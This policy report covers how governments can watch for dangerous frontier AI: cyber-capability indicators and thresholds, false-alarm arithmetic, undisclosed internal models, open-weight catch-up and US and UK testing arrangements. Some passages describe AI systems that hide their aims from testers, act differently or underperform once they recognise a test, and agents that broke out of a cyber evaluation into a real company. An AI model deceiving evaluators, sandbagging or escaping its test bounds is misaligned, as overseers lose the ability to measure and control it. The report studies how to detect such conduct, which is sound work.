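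### From a scenario to an indicator

GO-Science asks policy teams how they would know which future they were moving towards and what they would need to measure. One way to answer is to work backwards through a scenario and ask what someone could observe before each step. A useful sign appears early enough to act on and appears more often when the threat is real than when it isn't.

Slow Burn and Open Frontier show why the second condition matters. Both score 1 for capability, so officials could not tell them apart with a capability test. But many more groups have access to strong models in Open Frontier, and defence generally keeps up with attack only in Slow Burn. An official worried about misuse should track access and defence as well as capability.

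Take-Off is harder to watch for because the system hides its aims. A clean test result could mean that it is safe or that it is deceiving its testers. Better indicators would be facts the system can't easily disguise, such as how many critical services operators have connected to it and whether researchers can still follow its reasoning.

### Setting a threshold on a moving trend

An indicator also needs a threshold, which for AI has to allow for the speed of change. METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need. GO-Science cites METR figures showing that the length of tasks models complete in about half of attempts rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. This 180-fold increase is equivalent to doubling about every three months.

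The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023 and published its first public analysis of the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The findings feed into work with AI companies and national security partners, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI used METR's findings to estimate that the length of tasks models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.2 months.

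The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April that AI capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight, and that by the end of 2027 AI would complete in hours what takes software engineers weeks (Kendall, 2026, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*). If METR's 12-hour figure doubled every eight months, it would reach about 81 hours by then, or two working weeks. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 14 working weeks. Her projection holds at either pace if the trend continues. But she spoke of AI capabilities in general, while GO-Science cautions that METR's figures come from structured software tasks and don't directly measure messier work.

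The pace matters more when officials need time to respond. Suppose a serious attack becomes feasible once a model can do T hours of a specialist's work, defenders need L months to prepare, and the doubling time is d months. The alarm should then go off at:

threshold = T / 2^(L/d)

If T is 160 hours (about a month's work) and defenders need a year, a four-month doubling time puts the threshold at 160/2³ = 20 hours. With an eight-month doubling time, it would be about 57 hours. An official who set the threshold at 57 hours and then faced a four-month doubling time would get six months' warning instead of twelve.

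In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR said that measurements above 16 hours, just short of the 20-hour mark, were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. This limit also makes it harder to tell GO-Science's futures apart. AI completes software tasks that take people days in the slow trajectory and tasks that take a month or longer in the middle one, and METR's current tasks cannot show when a model passes from one level to the other.

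Testers can write longer tasks, but they need timings from skilled people doing them, and models may improve again in the meantime. Until better tests exist, an assessor should treat a score at the top of the scale as a minimum and rely more on other signs. Checks also need to be frequent. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 68% between quarterly meetings like those of the Pentagon's committee.

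### Indicators for an AI-enabled cyberattack

In one illustrative scenario, attackers use AI before October 2028 to find and exploit flaws in a British utility's computers, and at least 100,000 people lose water or power for three days. The two-year period matches the one the UK uses for malicious risks. For the attack to happen, a suitable model has to exist, attackers have to get hold of it and use it, and the utility's defences have to fail. An assessor could look for signs of each. The thresholds below are examples.

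| What to watch | Threshold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Longest cyber task a model completes 80% of the time | 20 hours of a specialist's work | Tests may have too few long tasks |
| Model takes over a defended test network unaided | Succeeds in half of attempts | Real defenders may be better or worse |
| Delay before open-weight models match the best closed ones at cyber tasks | Under six months | Companies may have stronger models they haven't announced |
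| Attacks on utilities or hospitals in which AI did most of the work | Two confirmed in three months | Investigators may not be able to tell what AI did |
| Whether attackers exploit serious flaws before operators fix them | They do so for half of such flaws | This could worsen for reasons unrelated to AI |

The delay in the third row gives defenders time. In GO-Science's Transformation Economy scenario, open-weight models trail the best systems by about 18 months, so a utility would have more than a year to fix flaws found using the leading models. If the delay fell below six months, many utilities might not finish in time.

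Before adopting a threshold, the assessor should check whether recent models have already passed it. If they have, it can't provide any new warning. Each indicator also needs a named person to watch it and an agreed response, such as emergency repairs or extra staff.

### Why most alarms can be false

A good indicator can still be wrong most of the time if the threat is rare. Suppose the attack has a 2% chance of happening in the period. An indicator goes off in 80% of cases in which the attack is coming and in 10% of cases in which it isn't. In 1,000 such periods, the results would be:

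| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack coming | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No attack coming | 98 | 882 | 980 |

Of the 114 alarms, only 16 are real, so the chance of an attack after an alarm is 16/114, or about 14%. Without an alarm, the chance falls to 4/886, or about 0.5%.

An alarm can be worth acting on even when 86% of alarms are false, because the risk has still risen sevenfold, from 2% to 14%. If emergency repairs cost £10 million and would prevent a £100 million loss, the expected saving is £2 million at a 2% risk, which doesn't justify the repairs, and £14 million at a 14% risk, which does.

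Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the attacks the indicator misses. If the indicator caught every attack, the share of alarms that were correct would rise only from 14% to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise that share to 62%.

For a risk without precedent, the 10% false-alarm rate is easier to check than the 80% detection rate. Officials can count how often an indicator goes off when no attack follows, but they have no past attacks to test it against. If it would catch only 40% of attacks, the chance of an attack after an alarm is about 7.5%.

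### Indicators that go off together

Adding indicators can make alarms less reliable if officials respond whenever any one of them goes off. With five independent indicators as accurate as the one above, 41% of quiet periods would have at least one false alarm, and the chance of an attack after an alarm would be only about 5%.

Requiring two alarms works much better, provided the indicators are independent. Both would go off in 12.8 of the 20 real cases and 9.8 of the 980 false ones, so the chance of attack when both go off is 57%. But suppose both rely on similar tests, so that after the first goes off, the second follows in 90% of real cases and 60% of false ones. Both then go off in 14.4 real cases and 58.8 false ones, and the chance drops to about 20%. If the second always gives the same result as the first, the chance stays at 14%, the same as with one alarm.

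AI trend figures often overlap in this way. The 12-hour figure that GO-Science cites and AISI's 4.2-month doubling time both draw on METR's measurements, so an assessor who treated them as separate confirmations would count much of the same evidence twice. Among the five indicators above, a single strong model could trigger both the skill test and the test-network attack. Evidence about repairs and real attacks comes from utilities and investigators, whose errors usually have different causes.

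## Where frontier AI is developed and what governments cannot see

Officials watching for a model that can take over a test network must first know which models exist, and companies hold most of that knowledge. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, lists 95 notable AI models from 2025. Industry produced 87 of them, while universities produced one alone and five with companies. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11, so these three companies account for 44%. The United States produced 50, China 30 and South Korea 5.

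Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, picks these models by hand for their technical advances, historical importance or citations, so the list does not include every model. The list also keeps growing, which probably explains why Stanford HAI's web page for the chapter later showed 59 models for the United States and 35 for China.

Computing power is harder to attribute to particular users. By the end of 2025 the world's AI chips had the capacity of 17.1 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), and the total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Nvidia made over 60% of that capacity, but a chip maker's share doesn't show who uses the chips. Training runs give a rough idea of who does. Companies carry out the largest ones, and Epoch AI's estimates for these range from about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, to about 6 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight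 model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

The table shows what a government sees without special access or spying. The groups overlap, since Alibaba is both a large company and, to the US government, a foreign one.

| Group | Notable models in 2025 | What a government sees by default | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | Most of industry's 87 | Released models and the companies' own test results | Newer internal models and most details of training |
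| Laboratories that have released nothing | None | Signs of scale, such as funding and hiring | What their models can do |
| Universities | 1, plus 5 with companies | Papers, and often code | Unpublished work |
| Independent developers | Not counted separately | Open-weight models and tools that people post publicly | Private changes to a model, and who runs it |
| Foreign laboratories, seen from Washington | China 30, South Korea 5 | Open-weight models and public services | Internal models |

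Developers can release a model without explaining how they built it. They withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models, and Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models.

Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model. *Under the Radar*, a 2026 paper from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, claims that the US government therefore has "no visibility" into the company. That may be too strong, because officials could ask its investors and chip suppliers, who know something about its size. But officials would still learn little about what its models can do.

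Independent developers usually start from someone else's model, which they train further or connect to tools such as a web browser. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. The company that trained an open-weight model can't monitor it on other people's computers, so the company often has no incidents to report.

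### Why companies keep models to themselves

An undisclosed model is one that a company uses internally but has not announced or released. Nearly every frontier model is undisclosed for a time, because engineers need weeks to make it refuse harmful requests and to reduce its running costs. Governments want companies to do this work, and a rule that penalised the delay would encourage hasty releases.

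Companies also have commercial reasons to delay releasing a model. In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), Delaney and Acharya point out that a model able to speed up AI research is worth more to its owner if competitors can't use it. They expected this incentive to grow as models improved. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and 20% expected a public release. One participant said that releasing a large model lets rivals copy its abilities by training on its answers, so a company might sell only smaller models derived from it. The incentives these participants describe are real, but the expectations of 20 people are weak evidence of what companies will do.

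*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that the public usually learns what a system can do around the time of its release, and that it is unclear whether companies assess internal systems the way they assess released ones. Regulators can also miss internal systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that the line between research and deployment is blurred, so rules that exempt research may leave out a model that already does a company's daily work.

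### The claim that hidden models are two months ahead

The America First Policy Institute estimates, without giving a method, that in early 2026 undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones. Its only example is OpenAI's o3, which the company announced in December 2024 and released four months later. That delay was twice as long as the estimate, and the public already knew about o3 during that time.

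The delay before the public learns of an advance in frontier AI varies widely. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (Buck and Anders) reports that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the advance behind its o1 model secret for ten months. It also reports that Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview about a month after starting to use it internally, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) puts the gap before the announcement at six weeks or more.

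Buck and Anders also guess that working inside an AI company is as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the employees Buck asked gave a similar median. This estimate is about information useful for AI safety, such as how companies train models to behave. Buck and Anders doubt that employees learn about new capabilities much earlier than outsiders do, so an assessor shouldn't treat the estimate as a second measurement of the same lead.

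An average lead of two months could also be misleading. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months, each able to do tasks twice as long as the last, and releases each one two months after finishing it. Its internal model is then no better than its public one for half the year, and one generation, or four months of progress, ahead for the other half. The lead averages two months, but a government worried about theft or misuse needs to plan for four.

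Buck and Anders think competition currently pushes companies to release models quickly, but a company well ahead of its rivals would feel less pressure to do so. The gap between what it has built and what it has released might then grow most when AI is speeding up its own development.

### Three proposals for disclosure

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after learning that users could bypass their safeguards. Over the next three weeks it eased and then lifted the controls. The leaked letter named only those two models, the America First Policy Institute reports, so foreign employees could have used a stronger successor that the government hadn't heard of. The institute sees the same gap in Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary testing for models that companies plan to release. It suggests three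 ways to close the gap:

- Extend the voluntary framework. Agencies would interpret the order's reference to models "under development" as covering undisclosed ones, and companies would give access as soon as a model matched or beat their best.
- Require access. The President would make leading companies submit such models to the National Security Agency, the Treasury and other agencies if they met the order's classified threshold for cyber capability or probably would.
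- Require or invite regular reports, perhaps monthly, on the capabilities of undisclosed models, the computing power they use and known security weaknesses.

The voluntary option is the easiest to start, but a company with something to hide can decline. Compulsory access would cover that company, though the institute doesn't say which law would let the President demand it. Reports would cost less than access and let agencies follow trends, but officials would depend on the companies' own tests.

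Companies have reasonable objections to all three. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, accept that disclosure could expose research strategy. News that one company had moved much of its computing power to internal use could also push others to do the same. They recommend publishing only summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence. This addresses the concerns about rivals fairly well, but they concede that it doesn't remove the risk that a regulator will dislike what it reads.

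The secrecy objection is less persuasive now that some companies have shown they can let outsiders in when they want to. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But the companies volunteered, and METR is a non-profit, not a government agency with the power to punish them.

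Testing also takes staff and computing power. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Models can improve a good deal in 90 days, so the rule about major updates matters more than the 90-day limit.

The institute's trigger needs more work. A company can't tell whether a model has passed a classified test unless it can run the test or hand the model over. One training run also produces many intermediate versions, any of which might be the company's best so far, and no company could submit them all. A cyber test would also miss a model that had improved only at biology, and the tests the institute wants for other dangers don't exist yet. Officials could set a date in each training run for a first check, and require another whenever the company's staff start using a new version for their own work.

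### How capability spreads

Other developers eventually reproduce most advances. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, describes a cycle in which one laboratory pulls ahead with a new method, and others work out what it did and catch up. Sometimes the method is published in a paper, and sometimes a product shows competitors that something is possible, which saves them from spending money on approaches that don't work.

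Distillation is a quicker method, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. The developer gets some of the strong model's skill without knowing how its maker produced it. Buck and Anders suspect that open-weight developers rely heavily on distillation. If so, their models' scores make these developers look closer to the leaders in research than they are. Because distillation requires the stronger model's answers, an undisclosed model is much harder to copy this way.

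Training a model to a given level of ability is also taking less computing power. Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after Grok 4 and scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests (148.2 against 147.4, well within the margin of error). Epoch AI estimates that it took about one eighty-sixth of the computing power to train. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Kimi's developers may have benefited from other companies' models. But even if the ratio is wrong by a factor of five, Kimi K2.5 needed far less computing power. Laws that apply only to very large training runs could miss models like it.

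People can also add capabilities to a model after training. A model that can only write text becomes more useful to an attacker once it can run code, remember earlier attempts and try again. A test of the original model may understate what it can do with these tools, and the developer who added them may be the only person who has tested the model and tools together.

### How long before anyone can download it

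Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which it matched the leading closed model. They used a lenient standard, counting a match if the open model won in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the scores. When they required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

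Both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Epoch can compare only released models that have enough public scores. If the best internal models are two months ahead, the gap between what a leading company has and what anyone can download is about six months, or eight by the stricter test.

The estimates for cyber attacks are similar. The UK's AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on narrow cyber tasks, and about as well as one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in AISI's earlier tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for the next version, GLM-5.3.

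An indicator that goes off when the lag drops below six months, like the one in the cyberattack example, has gone off on AISI's narrow tasks but not on its longer ones. Officials should decide in advance which test counts, and the longer tasks are probably closer to a real attack. On any of these figures, utilities have much less time than the 18 months GO-Science assumed in its Transformation Economy scenario.

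### Does dispersal hide capability or reveal it?

Having many developers makes a government's job harder. An agency can hold regular meetings with five companies, but not with everyone who has downloaded a model. It also can't get all the usage logs from one company, because no company has them all. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework does not appear to cover open models so far.

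But open release also lets a government test a model without anyone's permission. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and judged that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model when it came out, though the best closed American models were well ahead. CAISI could not have measured the model directly if Z.ai had kept it internal.

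Outsiders also find things that official testers may not look for. Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration that freely available models could run a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. According to Epoch AI, researchers used GLM-5.3 in October to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

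Many outside groups can be more likely to find a dangerous ability in a model than a few more skilled company teams. If 100 outside groups each have an independent 2% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. For three company teams with a 30% chance each, it is 66%. The outsiders' advantage shrinks if they all run the same standard tests, and some of those who find the ability may be criminals who keep quiet about it. Outsiders also make the discovery after release, when nobody can recall an open-weight model, whereas a company can fix or withdraw a closed one.

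Both sides of the argument are partly right, because dispersal is a serious problem for spotting misuse, while concentration in a few secretive laboratories is the bigger problem for knowing the upper limit of capability. When a model is released openly, outsiders can learn what it can do but not who is using it or for what. When a company offers a model as a closed service, it can watch its users, but outsiders have to rely on the company for much of what they know about the model. If a model is undisclosed, a government can see neither its capabilities nor its use.

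Open models take time to catch up with closed ones, which can give governments advance warning. If officials can test the best closed models today, they know roughly what anyone will be able to download in four to seven months. Without that access, they learn about a dangerous capability when everyone else does.

### When the state owned the laboratory

During the Second World War, the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Universities and companies did much of the work under government contracts, so officials did not have to ask a private owner what it had made. But not everyone in government was kept informed, and Harry Truman received his first full briefing on the bomb only after he became president in April 1945. Running its own project also did not give Washington a clear picture of Germany's. American investigators pieced that together after following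 the Allied armies into Europe.

Making nuclear bombs required uranium and plutonium from enormous plants, while anyone with enough storage can copy a published AI model. The nearest equivalent to those plants in AI is the chip supply. Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Tracking chips can help a government find where someone could train a large model, but it doesn't show what the model has learned.

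### What Beijing knows about its own laboratories

China's government has more power over its companies than the US government has over American ones, but its power to demand information only helps if officials know what to ask for. In a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, the researchers Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin write that China has no central body for AI safety. The Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning, share the work with other agencies. Some of these agencies lack the technical skill to assess a frontier model. Many of the best-qualified experts work at private research institutes, which can't make a company hand over its most advanced model or its internal logs.

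In the United States, CAISI has expertise, but no federal law requires companies to report dangerous capabilities to the government. Lee and Hedlin put CAISI's annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AISI.

Beijing has started to involve itself more directly, sending officials from the Cyberspace Administration and the planning commission to Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. Lee and Hedlin are outside observers, and Chinese leaders may have learned more from private briefings than the two researchers can tell. But meetings are a poor substitute for testing, and they argue that China still needs to choose testing teams and give them enough computing power.

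The timing matters especially in China because many of its leading models are open-weight. After release, the government can test the same files as everyone else, but it can no longer stop people from using them. Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, are preparing a scheme that would sort models into green, yellow and red before release. Developers could publish green models in full, release yellow ones in stages to vetted researchers, and hold back red ones until a review was complete.

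## Testing models before and after release

A company can let officials test a model without giving them a copy of it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that "access" can mean several things at the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence and helps protect military networks. The agency might use the model through a service the company runs, install a version on government computers, or receive one for testing the security of classified networks. A company that runs the service can see the testers' questions and end their access, while officials who have the model on their own computers can give it secret tasks.

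Testers also need to examine a model both with its full safeguards and with them reduced or removed. Companies train the models they release to refuse many harmful requests, so a model that fails a hacking task may have refused it rather than lacked the skill. Developers frequently give CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing these shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy, or what a user could do after getting past the refusals. Testing the release version shows how hard the refusals are to get past. A closed model with dangerous skills may be acceptable if its safeguards are strong, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards.

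### Setting the tasks

Britain's AISI runs two main kinds of cyber test, one of which is the capture-the-flag task. The model has to find a weakness in a small system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", which makes success easy to check. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time. No model could complete these tasks before April 2025.

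A real attacker has to use many such skills in a row, so AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it.

Human completion times like this one make a score easier to interpret, but many are estimates. For its set of shorter tasks, UK AISI timed experts on a little over a third and asked experts to estimate the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and few people have been timed on them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. These tasks therefore can't show whether a model has reached 20 hours of a specialist's work, the alarm level in the earlier cyberattack example.

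Easy tests can also hide differences between models. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, people who compared Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 often used tests on which both scored near the maximum. A later version of Mythos Preview was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks, but those tests barely showed it.

A badly isolated test can cause harm. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. In October CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advice on preventing this, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. The agencies tell testers to expect AI agents to find and exploit mistakes in the test setup. They recommend computers that are used once and discarded, a short list of permitted network connections, and a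 way to stop an agent quickly.

### Three successes in ten attempts

UK AISI ran Mythos Preview on The Last Ones ten times in April. The model took over the whole network in three runs and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. In May, UK AISI reported that a newer version of the model, supplied by Anthropic, had succeeded in six runs out of ten.

Ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty about how often a model would succeed in the long run. The last column below gives the exact 95% interval, assuming that each run is independent and has the same chance of success.

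| Model | Complete takeovers | Plausible long-run success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the result is reasonably compatible with true success rates between 7% and 65%. At a true rate of 7%, the model would succeed three or more times in ten only about 2.5% of the time, and at 65% it would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely.

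The intervals for the two versions overlap, so the improvement from three successes to six could be luck. If the versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of the nine successes in these 20 runs about 18% of the time. Testers would need roughly 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

The results on AISI's other range make luck a less likely explanation. The first version never completed "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the section simulating office computers. The newer version finished it in three of ten attempts. Since a model can improve this much without a new name or a public release, a test result applies only to the version tested. Officials who test a model once and then approve every version under that name could miss a serious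 change.

Small improvements on each step can also greatly increase the chance of completing the whole attack. Suppose a model has the same probability q of succeeding at each of the 32 steps, independently of the others. It then finishes with probability q³². A completion rate of 30% requires q to be 96.3%, and a rate of 60% requires 98.4%. Real steps vary in difficulty, but the calculation shows why a modest gain in reliability can make long attacks feasible quite suddenly.

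### What a model did and the most it could do

Some features of the range make Mythos Preview look more dangerous than it would be in practice. UK AISI gave it access to the network at the start, included no active defenders, and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside. In the simple model above, defenders who cut the chance of success at each step from 98.4% to 95% would reduce the completion rate from 60% to 19%.

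Other features of the tests make the model look weaker than it is. UK AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens (the pieces of words a model reads and writes), and results were still improving at that limit. For the shorter tasks, the limit was only 2.5 million tokens, and UK AISI used simple supporting software. It chose these restrictions to compare models over time, and it acknowledges that they understate what the models can do. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks with the limit in place, and it also solved the sixth every time when the limit was removed.

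An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 97% chance that at least one works. Against a real company, though, the first failure might alert the security staff, and later attempts might fail for the same reason as the first.

The earlier cyberattack example included an alarm for a model that takes over a defended test network in half of its attempts. The six successes out of ten don't set it off, because The Last Ones has no defenders. AISI is building test networks that have them. But even six successes out of ten on one of those would be compatible with a true rate of 26%, so officials should decide in advance how many runs they need, as well as what success rate should set off the alarm.

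### When a model recognises a test

Models may behave differently when they detect a test. The signs may include a simulated company with oddly tidy files and no customers, or a resemblance to tests described in the model's training text. The model might then behave more carefully than usual or perform worse than it could.

Suppose a model recognises that it is being tested in 80% of runs, and attempts something forbidden in 1% of those runs and 20% of the others. Testers would see forbidden behaviour in 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8% of runs. In ordinary use, where nothing looks like a test, the rate would be 20%.

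Testers can make their simulations more realistic and compare the results with records of how the model behaves after release. To find out whether a model is hiding a skill, they can train it briefly on similar tasks. If its score rises more than such brief training could plausibly explain, it probably had the skill already. None of these methods is conclusive, so a good result on a behaviour test should lower an assessor's estimate of the risk less than it would if the model couldn't recognise the test.

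### Who could test Mythos in April

Mythos Preview was an early test of how well governments could learn about a dangerous capability. Anthropic held the model back from general release because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. AISI soon published its own measurements.

The US government's access was less orderly. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax restrictions on some military uses of its models. Even so, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos by mid-April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff that month to discuss government use of the model and the company's security practices.

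Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that by late April the NSA and CAISI had the model but CISA did not. CISA helps protect civilian government networks and advises the operators of essential services, such as water companies. It would have to warn those operators of a threat, but it could not test the model for itself.

Officials could measure what Mythos could do because Anthropic chose to give them access.

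### The agreements of May 2026

In May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements, which dated from 2024, to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. All five companies now let CAISI test models before release and study them afterwards. CAISI said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

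Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. These arrangements give a small centre access to expertise and secret information about attackers that it could not easily acquire itself.

The total of 40 is hard to interpret without knowing how thorough the tests were or whether a company ever delayed a model because of a test. The agreements are voluntary, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that CAISI has no permanent basis in law. A later administration could close it without Congress repealing a law.

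Other agencies also wanted to test models. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should do it.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump settled much of that argument on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department's standards institute, which is CAISI's parent body, has only a consulting role.

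The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. These partners get early access so they can improve the security of essential services.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though press accounts often count them from public release. If partners received a model 60 days before the public, officials could start testing it 90 days before public release. The phrase "up to" also makes 30 days a maximum, so a company could offer a week and still be within the framework. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Thirty days is probably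 long enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to design new ones or repair the flaws a model finds.

The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. But Breaking Defense (2026) explains that a company can't opt out of the NSA's assessment. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained that the agency applies the label through a test that developers can't see or contest. He is right about the label, but its direct effect is limited because the NSA needs the company's cooperation to test a model before release, and a covered company can refuse to hand the model over.

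In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed ways the framework could leave gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also came with no new money. And if companies did take part, the government would hold sensitive details about the most capable models, making it a target for foreign spies.

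Three days after the order, a national security memorandum told intelligence and defence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA therefore both tests these models and uses them. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, the agency has used Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to evaluate how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The hacking ability that the NSA has to assess as a danger also makes a model useful to it. Using the models should improve the agency's tests, but it may also make the agency reluctant to publicise or restrict a useful model.

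### The June export controls

Later in June the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, export controls, to bar foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls effectively took both models off the market, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before it lifted the controls.

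The controls also affected part of the government. Defense One reported that some NSA units temporarily lost access to Mythos 5. The agency responsible for judging such models therefore could not fully use one of the most capable.

The order can't stop a release, but officials showed the same month that they could restrict a model under other powers. A company may therefore expect trouble if it refuses voluntary testing. It may also worry that sharing test results frankly will lead to controls, which would be a reason to share less.

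Companies continued to cooperate while the framework was unfinished. Officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said it had given the government early access to a cyber model.

### A framework for participants only

The agencies finished the framework by the August deadline, and officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had decided to show the details only to companies taking part. Allied governments could not tell whether they might qualify as trusted partners. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

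The White House also told major developers that the testing programme would exclude open-weight models. On the same day, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice, Nextgov/FCW reported in *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that his agency wanted "access to all the models". He didn't say whether any developer had provided an unreleased model, and it wasn't clear from his remarks that the programme was fully running.

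The United States therefore has two testing arrangements, and it is unclear how they fit together.

| | CAISI agreements | Framework under Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic | Participants not announced |
| Lead role | Commerce Department | NSA decides which models are covered |
| Subject | National security risks, including cyber, biological and chemical ones | Advanced cyber capability |
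| Access | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Publication | Some findings, until officials reportedly stopped it in June | Classified tests and an unpublished framework |

### How much secrecy testing needs

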